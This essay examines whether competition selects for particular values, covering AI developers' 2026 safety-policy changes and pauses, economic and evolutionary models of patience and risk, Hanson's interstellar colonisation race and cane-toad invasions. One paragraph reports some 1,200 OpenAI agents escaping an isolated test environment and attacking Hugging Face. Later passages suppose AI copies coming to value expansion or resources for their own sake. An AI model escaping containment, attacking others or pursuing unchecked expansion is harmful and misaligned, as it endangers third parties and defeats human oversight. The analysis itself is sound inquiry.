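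The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying highly capable models in some cases. If it has a clear lead, it will delay them as needed, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It will also delay them if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause but doesn't promise one. The firmest commitments therefore apply when a delay would least weaken its position against rivals.

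This was deliberate adaptation. No rival had driven Anthropic out of the market, and the company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Like the governments in Bostrom's argument, it gave up a protection in advance.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave three reasons besides competition: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned towards growth and competitiveness, and no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. A company also has an interest in presenting an unpopular decision as one its rivals forced on it.

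The same announcement describes competition spreading safety practices. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and the approach later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Firms copied a practice that imposed some burden on them, which is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom.

None of this looks like a lasting change of values. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the company could restore the pledge in a tenth. But dropping the pledge could still have lasting effects if the company trains a dangerous model in the meantime.

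### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed development more broadly. Strong competition did not prevent OpenAI from pausing in response to a danger.

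More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary, but does not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They disagreed about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

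In an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. These rivals seem caught in an arms race that all of them would like to leave. They evidently haven't come to value speed for its own sake, since they agree that they are moving too fast.

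The developers kept competing despite agreeing in public. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early October, including a Claude model that cost about 75% less to run than its predecessor. Developers can release cheaper products while slowing progress at the frontier, so these launches don't prove hypocrisy. Holland & Knight also warn that American antitrust law could treat a formal agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output.

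Anthropic then slowed down on its own. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training its next one from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before new models could help with AI research. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

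Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up about half of it. Anthropic therefore accepted a real competitive disadvantage nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, even though no pledge required it to. This suggests that the February revision changed what the company was willing to promise more than what it wanted, although the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

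The company's shares were up 8% on the news, according to a *Financial Times* figure cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, so investors did not immediately punish the decision. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community.

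One of those critics, the blogger thezvi, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that the safety standards it wants them to copy are far too low. He also quotes Amodei, who asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice. If Amodei is right, competition for staff rewards some of the caution that competition for customers may penalise.

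Staff turnover can also change a company's values without anybody changing their mind. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Jon Benton left around the same time and said AI companies were underinvesting in safety. If the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will on average be less worried. That would be selection on values inside a company, but two departures don't establish a trend, and Amodei's account of recruitment suggests the opposite effect.

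How much ground a cautious developer loses depends partly on whether its rivals are copying it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies waited longer to release new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might stay the same or widen. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

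These are estimates for a slowdown that has not happened, but they show a weakness in simple growth calculations, which treat each competitor's growth rate as fixed. When a leader slows down, followers that depend on it slow down too. This protects a company like Anthropic less, because its closest American rivals can make much of their progress without copying it.

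## Which attitudes to time and risk survive long-run competition?

The evidence so far covers a few experiments and a few months of decisions by AI companies. Economists and biologists have used mathematical models to work out what competition favours over centuries. Most of these models concern attitudes that any agent needs, whatever its aims, because it has to weigh the present against the future, decide which risks to take, and form beliefs about what will happen.

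### Patience

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, β. An agent with a β of 0.97 values a benefit a year away at 97% of the same benefit today. In 1928 Frank Ramsey suggested that if households differed in patience, society would split into two classes, with the more patient living in comfort and the rest at subsistence. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980.

In Becker's model, households live forever, earn wages and can save at an interest rate *r*. A household keeps its consumption steady if β(1 + *r*) = 1, where a higher β means more patience. It runs down its savings to consume more now if the product is below one, and keeps saving if it is above one. The economy settles only when nobody wants to save more, so the interest rate ends at the level where the most patient household keeps its consumption steady. If that household has a β of 0.97, the rate is about 3.1%.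 A household with a β of 0.95 would need about 5.3% to hold on to its capital, so it spends what it has and then lives on its wages. The most patient household ends up owning all the capital.

Becker assumed that nothing unexpected happens, that households can't borrow against future wages, and that each keeps the same discount factor forever. Since people die, the last assumption requires a dynasty whose heirs are all as patient as its founder, and one spendthrift heir can undo several generations of saving. The limit on borrowing protects the impatient, who lose their savings but keep their wages. If they could borrow against their future wages, they would eventually have almost nothing to live on.

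The process is also slow. Suppose each agent has logarithmic utility, so every doubling of its consumption is worth the same to it. In a simple market economy, each agent then consumes a share 1 − β of its wealth each year. An agent with a β of 0.99 consumes 1% and one with a β of 0.97 consumes 3%. If the more patient agent starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it needs about 450 years to reach 99%.

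### Parents, children and copies

Markets favour the most patient agent available, but human evolution may have favoured some impatience. To explain why, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994) asked in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* what discount rate people would have if no mutation that changed it could spread.

He considered a mother who can give up a little of her own chance of survival to improve her daughter's chance a generation later, when the daughter reaches the same age. At that age the daughter can expect as many further children as her mother could. But a rare gene in the mother has only a one-half chance of being in the daughter, so the sacrifice breaks even for the gene only if the daughter gains twice what the mother loses. If the population grows at a rate ρ, a later birth is also a smaller fraction of the whole, so over a generation of length *T* the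 gain has to be 2*e*^(ρ*T*) times the loss. Money invested at an interest rate *i* grows by a factor of *e*^(*iT*) over the same time. Setting the two equal gives

*i* = (ln 2)/*T* + ρ

For most of human history the population grew so slowly that ρ was close to zero. With a generation time of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, the formula gives 2.4% a year. Rogers rounds this to about 2%, which he considers close to real long-term interest rates.

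The 2 in the formula is one divided by the relatedness of parent and child. An exact copy has a relatedness of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the first term becomes zero, as Rogers points out. An agent that reproduces by exact copying therefore has no reason to value its successor's gains at less than its own. Ageing gives people another reason for impatience, because they can expect fewer children as they get older. By Rogers's calculations, a woman of 20 should discount a benefit five years away at 5.9% a year, and one that arrives when she is 40 at an average of 3.2% a year. Software that doesn't age would not have this reason for impatience either.

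Collins, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, a commentary on the paper, reports that the economists Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes found serious problems with the derivation. Rogers considers one transfer at a time, but mothers can help their daughters at many ages, and the result also depends on how the risk of death varies with age. Measured discount rates are typically above 10% a year, far higher than the 2% he predicted. These objections weaken his figure more than they weaken the point about copying, since a gene loses less from a delay when every descendant inherits it than when half of them do.

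Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart had already modelled exact inheritance in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), and found that selection favours agents who act as if maximising the undiscounted sum of the welfare of present and future generations. According to Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, the clans in their model save different amounts and compete under a ceiling on total population. The winning clan follows the economists' golden rule, saving the share of income that gives the highest consumption per head that can continue indefinitely. A clan that saves less consumes more at first but has less capital to support its descendants.

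Real societies don't generally save that much. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that rich Western countries save well below the golden-rule level, while some Asian countries come closer. This could mean that the model is wrong, or that people inherited a level of patience selected under conditions unlike those it describes. Hansson and Stuart also found that selection favours more work and saving in harsher environments, so even if it always favoured patience, it would not favour the same way of life everywhere.

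Exact copying does not remove ρ, the population growth rate, from Rogers's formula. If a population of copies doubles every year, a copy made now will be two by next year, so an agent that waits a year must make two copies to catch up. An agent that copies early may therefore look impatient, although it cares about later copies as much as earlier ones and is only avoiding ending up with fewer. Robson shows that the effect reverses in a shrinking population, where it is better to have offspring later. Once expansion ends and ρ falls to zero, exact copiers that face no other risks should hardly discount at all.

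Robin Hanson drew this conclusion early, in *Evolved Preferences* (1997). He expected that as agents became able to pass on information by means other than sex, the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would prevail. He predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians update their beliefs on evidence using the rules of probability), unlike the impatient young risk-takers who dominate science fiction. His prediction of risk aversion needs a separate argument.

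### How much to stake

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake in order to grow as fast as possible over many bets. Suppose an agent can bet any share *f* of its wealth at even money on an event that has a 60% chance of happening. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In the long run it wins 60% of its bets, so its wealth grows per bet at the rate

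*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* is 0.2, where 0.6/(1 + *f*) equals 0.4/(1 − *f*). The table shows how different stakes change a starting wealth of 1.

| Share staked | Long-run growth rate per bet | Average wealth after 100 bets | Median wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 7 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 50% | −3.4% | 13,800 | 0.03 |
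| 100% | ruin at the first loss | 83 million | 0 |

An agent that stakes half its wealth on each bet will almost certainly end up poor, even though a few extremely lucky runs make its average wealth enormous. Any stake above about 39% makes wealth shrink in the long run.

The stake that maximises *g* also maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which is why evolutionary arguments about risk often favour logarithmic utility. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn, 2003) offers a proof that a population with any other preference under risk will almost certainly disappear relative to one with logarithmic utility. This conclusion holds when the whole population shares the same luck, as all of a single gambler's wealth does, but many biological risks are not shared in this way.

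### Separate and shared risks

An animal faces the same annual risk of death whether lightning kills one animal in a thousand each year or a drought kills the whole population once in a thousand years. But lightning removes almost exactly 0.1% of a large population each year, while drought eventually wipes out the species. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that when all risks strike individuals separately, selection favours the type with the most expected offspring. When the environment also varies, the favoured type is strictly less averse to separate risks than to shared ones.

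Suppose that environment *s* occurs with probability π*ₛ* and that individuals of some type then leave *mₛ* offspring on average. The long-run growth rate of the type is

Σ*ₛ* π*ₛ* ln *mₛ*

Separate risks affect the sum only through the average *mₛ*, so the type should be neutral towards them. Shared risks make *mₛ* itself vary, and bad years then lower the sum heavily because of the logarithm. This neutrality applies to numbers of offspring, so an animal may still be cautious about food, since a second meal usually adds less to its chances of breeding than the first.

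Hanson suggested that this could explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. But people might also fear a collapse more because nobody would be left to help them.

Whether copies of an agent face independent or shared risks can make a very large difference. Imagine 1,000 copies that are each offered an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. They all stake everything and share the proceeds equally after each round. If each copy bets on its own coin, about 600 win each round, so their total wealth grows by about 20% a round, or roughly 38-fold after 20 rounds. If they all bet on the same coin, the first loss ruins them all.

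Sharing the proceeds matters as much as using separate coins. If each copy kept its own winnings and went on staking everything, probably none of the 1,000 would have anything left after 20 rounds. Lawrence Blume and David Easley make a related point in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008). Other economists had argued that overconfident investors could survive as a group, since a few get lucky and become very rich. Blume and Easley replied that with any fixed number of such investors, each one's share of wealth eventually falls towards zero, so the group's share does too. Their investors never redistribute their gains, whereas growth in Robson's population continually spreads success over new individuals, who then face separate risks.

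Selection could make a line of AI copies quite willing to risk individual members. The line loses little when a copy fails if the others hold its memories and the line pools its resources. People usually have much more to lose from their own deaths, so a person and a copy with the same aims might reasonably accept very different risks.

But identical copies also share many risks. They have the same security flaws, and the same misleading evidence is likely to fool all of them. They may depend on the same chip supplier or the same government's permission to operate. Even when each copy bets on its own coin, all the copies use the same reasoning to estimate that their coins have a 60% chance of landing favourably. Suppose the true chance is 95% in half the rounds and 25% in the other half, which still averages 60%. Copies that staked everything and pooled the results would multiply their wealth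 by 1.9 in a good round and by 0.5 in a bad one, so one good round and one bad round would leave them with 95% of what they had. Their wealth would therefore shrink in the long run, even though they bet on separate coins.

The surviving copies' caution would thus depend on how much they have in common. Copies that do unrelated work in different places face mostly separate risks in that work, but a hidden flaw in their shared design could still destroy them all. Selection would favour strong caution about such flaws, which could include deliberate variety among the copies.

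Robson illustrates the benefit of variety with animals that face either a snowy or a clear winter, each with a probability of one half. In the extreme case, white animals survive only snowy winters and dark animals survive only clear ones, so a type that is always the same colour is certain to die out. A type whose members turn white or stay dark at random loses half its members every year but never all of them. Robson applies the same reasoning to squirrels storing nuts. A squirrel that gathers enough for a long winter has a one-half chance of surviving the autumn, while one that gathers enough for only a short winter has a three-quarters chance. If one winter in a hundred is long, the fittest type has only 3% of its members prepare for it, and these keep the type going when a long winter kills the other 97%.

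The members of a successful line of copies might therefore behave in many different ways while sharing the same aims. An observer could easily mistake this variety for a diversity of values.

Shared risks also affect patience. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that when individuals face only independent risks of death, evolution selects a discount rate equal to population growth plus mortality. Shared risks to survival push the rate above that sum. Suppose births double a population every year, but in half of all years a disaster kills three quarters of it. Two doublings and one disaster cancel out, so in the long run the population doesn't grow. An agent that delays having offspring by a year misses a doubling but still faces the disasters, which strike old and young alike, so it should discount by a factor of two each year.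 If individuals faced the same average risk of death independently, in a population of constant size, the factor would be only 1.6.

In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins suggests that droughts, crop failures and changes in climate exposed early humans to a lot of shared risk, which may help explain why people are more impatient than Rogers predicted. Exact copying removes one evolutionary reason for impatience, but copies that depend on one vulnerable system could still face similar pressure to be impatient, because its failure would threaten them all at once.

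Later work has qualified the rule that selection penalises shared risk. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, give conditions under which shared variation in the fertility of the young raises long-run growth, although the same variation among the old lowers it. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes gradual variation in birth and death rates from disasters that instantly reduce a population, and finds that selection treats the two differently. A prediction about AI copies would therefore need to specify when in a copy's working life a risk occurs and how suddenly.

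### Accurate beliefs

An agent also has to estimate probabilities, and rivals can profit from its mistakes. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a single number, the survival index. They assume complete markets, in which people can trade in advance a claim on goods in any possible future circumstance. They also assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. If the same random process generates events in every period, trader *i* has the index

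*sᵢ* = ln β*ᵢ* − Σ*ₛ* *pₛ* ln(*pₛ*/*qᵢₛ*)

where *pₛ* is the true probability of event *s* and *qᵢₛ* is the probability that trader *i* gives it. The sum is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs. It is zero if they are exactly right and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, in the sense that its consumption falls towards zero.

The index follows from how people trade. In equilibrium, each trader buys claims on a future circumstance until the last unit is worth its price. What that unit is worth depends on how patient the trader is, how likely it thinks the circumstance is, and how much it would value extra consumption there. With logarithmic utility, the consumption of two traders after *t* periods therefore has the ratio

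*cᵢ*/*cⱼ* = *k*(β*ᵢ*/β*ⱼ*)^*t* × (*Qᵢ*/*Qⱼ*)

Here *k* is a constant that reflects their starting wealth, and *Qᵢ* is the probability that trader *i* gave in advance to the whole sequence of events that happened. Over a long period, the logarithm of this ratio grows by an average of *sᵢ* − *sⱼ* per period. Inaccurate traders lose because they buy too many claims on sequences that don't occur.

Suppose a fair coin decides each period's event, and one trader thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. The relative entropy of this belief is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. To hold even with an accurate rival, the trader has to be more patient, with a log discount factor higher by the same amount. A discount factor β of 0.99 against the rival's 0.97 is almost exactly enough, since ln(0.99/0.97) is also about 0.0204. If the two were equally patient, the mistaken trader's wealth relative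 to its rival's would typically fall to about 13% of its starting value after 100 periods.

If the two traders' indexes are exactly equal, their shares still don't settle. Who is ahead at any moment depends on luck, and over time each trader repeatedly comes close to owning everything. Prices swing back and forth between the levels their beliefs imply.

Alvaro Sandroni had reached a similar result in 2000. In his model, traders own shares in trees that produce varying amounts of fruit, which represents dividends. As Blume and Easley (2007) summarise it in *Market Competition and Selection*, if some traders have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive among traders with equal discount factors. If nobody has correct beliefs, the market can only select the best beliefs available. They quote the economist Armen Alchian, who compared competition to a race in which "the award goes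 to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

Selection can also favour some ways of learning over others. Blume and Easley consider equally patient traders who all eventually learn the truth but start with models of differing complexity. Traders with more parameters to estimate learn more slowly and vanish, although their losses build up much more gradually than those of traders with a permanent bias. A trader can therefore lose by allowing for possibilities that turn out not to matter. But a trader whose simpler model leaves out the truth may never learn it.

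Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index, even though they matter a great deal in Kelly's bet. This is because two traders with the same patience and accurate beliefs agree on the value of every claim relative to their needs. They divide each period's resources according to a fixed rule, so the cautious one never vanishes. The Kelly rule wins when Blume and Easley compare fixed investment rules and hold the saving rate constant. But in the complete-market model, traders also choose how much to save, and saving more can make up for a slower-growing portfolio.

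### Where the results fail

Accuracy can be a disadvantage if markets are incomplete. In an example by Blume and Easley, two equally patient traders can invest in only one asset, which doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, while the other thinks it will triple. The optimist saves more, and the accurate trader has no way to bet against him. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from one half to below 2% within 11 periods. If the two could also trade a claim that paid only when the optimist was right, the accurate trader could profit from his mistake. Real markets lack many such claims, particularly on events several decades away.

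Growth also changes which traits survive. If total resources grow at a rate *g* forever, the index gains the term (1 − γ)*g*, where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to the trader. This measure is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for traders who are more easily satisfied. With growth of 2% a year, a trader whose γ is 2 has an index 0.02 lower than an equally patient trader with logarithmic utility, which is about the same handicap as believing that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. Even in an economy without risk, the easily satisfied trader consumes more now because it expects to be rich later and to have less use for extra wealth then. A growing economy therefore favours traders who are harder to satisfy, as well as those who are more patient or accurate.

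Beliefs sometimes help to bring about the events they concern, so the market has no fixed truth to reward. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) gives an example with two possible events and two consumers, each of whom thinks a different event has a 60% chance. Whichever event the market as a whole considers likelier actually has a 60% chance. When one event happens first, the consumer who expected it becomes richer, which moves the market's average belief towards his and makes him right more often. He usually ends up dominating, but his rival usually would have if the other event had happened first. In such cases, competition can produce a lasting winner even though no trait was fittest from the beginning.

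All the market models measure success by wealth. In Blume and Easley's models, which they describe as "distinctly not biological", traders live forever and have no children. Rogers, by contrast, assumes that consumption improves survival. A rich family with few children can gain a larger share of an economy's capital while its share of the population falls. The link between wealth and the number of descendants has varied greatly over human history, but it could be much closer for digital minds if they can buy hardware and run copies of themselves on it.

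Present-day finance shows few signs that selection has run its full course. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, argues that a century of large markets is far too short for the best investment strategies to dominate. The prices of land and of stocks as a whole still rise and fall in ways that later payouts don't explain. Few funds reinvest most of their gains, and many of the very long-term trusts that would do so are legally unenforceable. The post predicts that funds close to the Kelly rule will eventually take over unless the world coordinates to block them. Many funds apparently follow such rules already, but they don't yet dominate prices. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, since even a large difference in patience can take centuries to have its full effect.

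### What patient agents might want

These results don't show which aims would win. In the market models, "consumption" is anything an agent spends resources on besides growth, whether luxury, scientific research, caring for strangers or making paperclips. Two agents with the same patience and equally accurate beliefs can both survive in a bounded economy with complete markets, however much their aims differ. Selection constrains how they pursue those aims by penalising impatience, badly judged risks and wishful thinking.

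Aims could still spread by association. If the most patient agents in the first population happened to care mainly about military glory, that concern would become more common along with patience, even though it contributed nothing to their success. The values that dominated later would then depend partly on which agents happened to be patient at the start. People who design AI systems would therefore have some influence over the outcome, since they could try to give good aims to the systems most likely to last.

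Some aims are also hard to combine with extreme patience. An agent that wants a monument to exist in a million years can save now and build later, but one that wants to relieve the suffering of people alive today has to spend while they are alive. In these models, that spending puts it at a competitive disadvantage, just as spending on luxury would. The most patient agent spends so little each year that it may resemble an agent that values expansion for its own sake, until it begins to use its savings.

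## Does competition favour agents that value expansion for its own sake?

A pure expander values growth and the acquisition of resources for their own sake. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts", a term he later regretted because it makes them sound like pests. An agent that wants paperclips must at some point stop expanding and make some, whereas a locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. The best-developed argument that competition favours this kind of behaviour is a model of space settlement. In that model, selection rewards speed, and it takes a further argument to show that selection also favours valuing expansion for its own sake.

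### A race between the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson models colonists who send "seeds" to other star systems. A seed that arrives safely builds up an economy and then launches seeds of its own. The colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how fast and far to send them, and how well to protect them. A longer stay lets them launch more seeds but delays the launch, and a longer flight spreads the colonists farther but loses more seeds on the way.

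Suppose a colony has resources *R* to spend on launches, each seed costs *C*, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the flight. The expected number of surviving seeds is then

*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*)

If *G* were 2 at the front of the wave, some colonists could fly further before landing, lose more seeds and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This process settles only when *G* has fallen to 1. The leaders are then the colonists who just replace themselves while advancing at the highest average speed, counting the time spent at each stop.

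Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Let seeds fly at half the speed of light, and let one in ten survive every ten light-years.

| Length of stay | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives on average | Time per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 | 3 light-years | 16 years | 19% |
| 20 years | 10 | 10 light-years | 40 years | 25% |
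| 60 years | 100 | 20 light-years | 100 years | 20% |

The colonists who stay 20 years take the lead. If one of their colonies spent a tenth of its resources on art or leisure, it could launch only nine seeds, and its line would advance about 2% more slowly. After a million years that line would be nearly 6,000 light-years behind, and faster colonists would already have taken the best systems in between. Diverting a small share of resources from expansion does more damage at a frontier than in a contest over shares of a total, because the faster type only has to arrive first and doesn't have to multiply enormously to crowd out the slower one.

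The race is also very wasteful. In the example, nine out of ten seeds die, because the surviving lines are those that risked long flights. Colonists also put a lot of resources into protection. Hanson calculates that if the risk per light-year is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds achieve only as much as a million that are twice as penetrating. Colonists also have no competitive reason to spare a system they are about to leave. The race is wasteful because nobody owns the empty systems ahead. With secure claims, a colonist could travel slowly and still find its systems unoccupied, but Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce claims against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

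The result depends on strong conditions. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a non-technical version of the argument, assumes that technology has stopped improving and is available to everyone. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can send later, richer expeditions to overrun colonists who break its rules. Once its growth slows, it can never catch the fastest colonists. The argument also needs enough variety among colonists, enough stability of character between generations, and enough generations. Hanson made only a modest claim for this detailed scenario, estimating at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

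The argument may be weakest in its assumption about the number of generations. A front that crosses 100,000 light-years in ten-light-year hops goes through 10,000 rounds of selection. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with a model of long-range settlement, which involves few generations and may therefore produce different strategies. If a single voyage can reach another galaxy, selection has few generations in which to act, and the first settlers' aims matter much more.

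Competition at the frontier may not decide who holds the space behind it, which is nearly all of settled space. In the 1998 model, colonists who fall behind keep the preferences of the frontier and rush to catch up. The wave uses the resources that are easy to take and leaves the rest, so a region it has crossed could look almost untouched. The 2008 version gives more weight to colonists who stay. Leaving a few behind barely slows a line, and because conquering a developed system takes more resources than the system is worth, those who stay could hold it indefinitely. Hanson says that selection hardly determines which types stay, so their strategies could be "somewhat arbitrary". The fastest travellers might then control only a thin shell, while most of settled space belongs to whomever they happened to leave there. This would still be a kind of lock-in, but selection would not have determined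 most of the values locked in.

### Cane toads

No one has observed competition to settle other stars, but biologists have studied a faster kind of expansion on Earth, the spread of cane toads across Australia. People released the toads in north-eastern Queensland in 1935. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the invasion advanced by at most 15 km a year in its early decades and by 55 to 60 km a year more recently. Toads in long-settled areas move less than 10 metres a night on average, while those at the front move more than 200. Offspring raised in the same conditions still move at rates similar to their parents', so much of the difference seems to be inherited. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* reports that toads in the species' native range are sedentary too, which means that the toads at the front have sped up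 and those in Queensland have not simply slowed down.

Two processes could explain this. In spatial sorting, the fastest toads reach new ground first and can breed only with one another, so their offspring inherit speed from both parents, and the fastest of those offspring form the next front. *After the games are over* traces another name for this process, the "Olympic Village effect", to earlier work on invasions. Natural selection may also favour speed, since the first arrivals face less competition. But spatial sorting can gather fast toads at the front even if they leave fewer offspring than slower toads would.

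The toads' legs have changed in a more complicated way than the idea of a race suggests. At one site, longer-legged toads arrived first and shorter-legged ones followed over the next ten months. But Hudson and colleagues scanned skeletons from both ends of the range and found that the lower leg bone was 12.5% shorter in front toads than in Queensland toads, and the upper arm bone 9.2% longer. They suggest that front toads travel in series of short bounds, with strong forelimbs to absorb the landings. Hudson, Brown and Shine (2016), in *It is lonely at the front*, measured more than 3,000 toads and found that legs were shortest, relative to the body, where toads had arrived 11 to 20 years earlier, and longer both at the front and in the oldest populations. Selection for efficient movement may have shortened them first, and sorting may then have lengthened them again. Llewelyn, Phillips and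 colleagues (2010), in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, found that front toads have more endurance than toads from a long-colonised area but are no faster, which fits travelling long distances better than sprinting.

Mobility has drawbacks for the fast toads. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads from one site and found that those with longer legs and narrower heads had smaller gonads. Spinal arthritis is probably another drawback. Researchers disagreed about whether fast travel or hot weather caused it until the two camps reanalysed the data together. Their paper, *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal* (Brown, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019), concluded that both matter. *Spinal arthritis in cane toads across the Australian landscape*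 adds weaker immune function as a possible drawback.

Laboratory invasions show the same effect under better control. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, populations that could sort themselves by speed spread 8.9% farther in ten generations than populations that the experimenters kept shuffling. The sorted populations also had 41 times the variance in speed, and they included the two slowest invasions. In a similar experiment, *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, the animals at the edge evolved lower rates of population growth, perhaps because they spent energy on movement instead of eggs. Frontiers therefore tend to favour speed, but how fast any particular population spreads depends a good deal on luck.

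The toads support Hanson's claim that a frontier can select quickly for speed at the expense of other things, but not the idea that the result is permanent. Within three years of the toads' arrival at Kelehear and Shine's site, less mobile toads that invested more in reproduction increasingly dominated the population. They could take over because they arrived behind the front and bred faster. Hanson's settled systems might resist latecomers better, but the toads give us reason to doubt that the types favoured at the frontier will continue to dominate the places they settle.

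The analogy is weaker still when it comes to aims, because a toad can lead an invasion without wanting to spread. *Is the behavioural divergence between range-core and range-edge populations of cane toads* does note that toads at the invasion front are more exploratory and more willing to take risks, so they differ from other toads in temperament as well as anatomy.

### From speed to values

Hanson's colonists could also stay in front without valuing expansion. They might habitually launch seeds a fixed number of years after landing, which would work well if every star system were alike. If systems differ, a colonist that wants to stay in front and can calculate how should beat one that follows a habit.

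Hanson applied this reasoning to evolution in general in *On Evolved Values* (2021). Evolution selects creatures that behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. In humans, this behaviour comes from what he calls a "big mess" of habits and desires, which we understand poorly. But the goal of having many descendants is easy to state, and agents that know it can work out how to reach it in circumstances their ancestors never met. He therefore expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they "simply value more descendants". He thinks this holds for both biological and artificial descendants, under almost any institutions. If a world government decided who could reproduce, for example, evolution would favour those who were good at winning its approval, which they would seek in order to reproduce.

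Wanting descendants is slightly different from wanting growth. A commenter on a later post of Hanson's asked what an agent that wants descendants is trying to reproduce, since nobody would be happy with a million children who were mindless frogs. An agent that values only expansion can accept anything that grows.

The obvious objection is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals want fitness and has never done so. Even people who understand natural selection rarely try to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex, friends, respect and healthy children, and they use contraception.

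Part of the explanation is that the abstract goal would have been useless to our ancestors. They had no theory for predicting which actions would lead to more great-grandchildren, and they died before they could see the results. Desires for things they could see and touch guided them better, at least while the environment stayed much the same. An agent able to predict the effects of its actions over centuries would not have this difficulty. A designer could also write the goal in directly, so evolution would not have to build it out of small mutations.

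But an agent can reason about fitness without wanting it, as biologists do. For competition to favour this goal, some agents would have to start with it, pass it on, and do better because of it. Their advantage might be small, because estimating how each decision will affect one's descendants in a thousand years takes time and computing power. Simpler aims, such as gaining and keeping territory, could lead to nearly the same decisions with much less of both.

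The human case may therefore count against Hanson's abstract goal but support the pure expander. People love their children for their own sake because ancestors who did so left more descendants than those who didn't. Agents that live by gathering resources could come to love resources in the same way. Carlsmith suggests a similar pressure towards valuing instrumental goods, such as power and growth, for themselves. He thinks that each step may bring a competitive edge, so selection would not need to start with a fully formed locust. He offers this as a possibility, and no experiment has tested it. An agent that loves growth can also take territory it can't defend, just as people who love food can eat too much. Selection would then curb the love of growth wherever it led to losses.

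### What agents say they value

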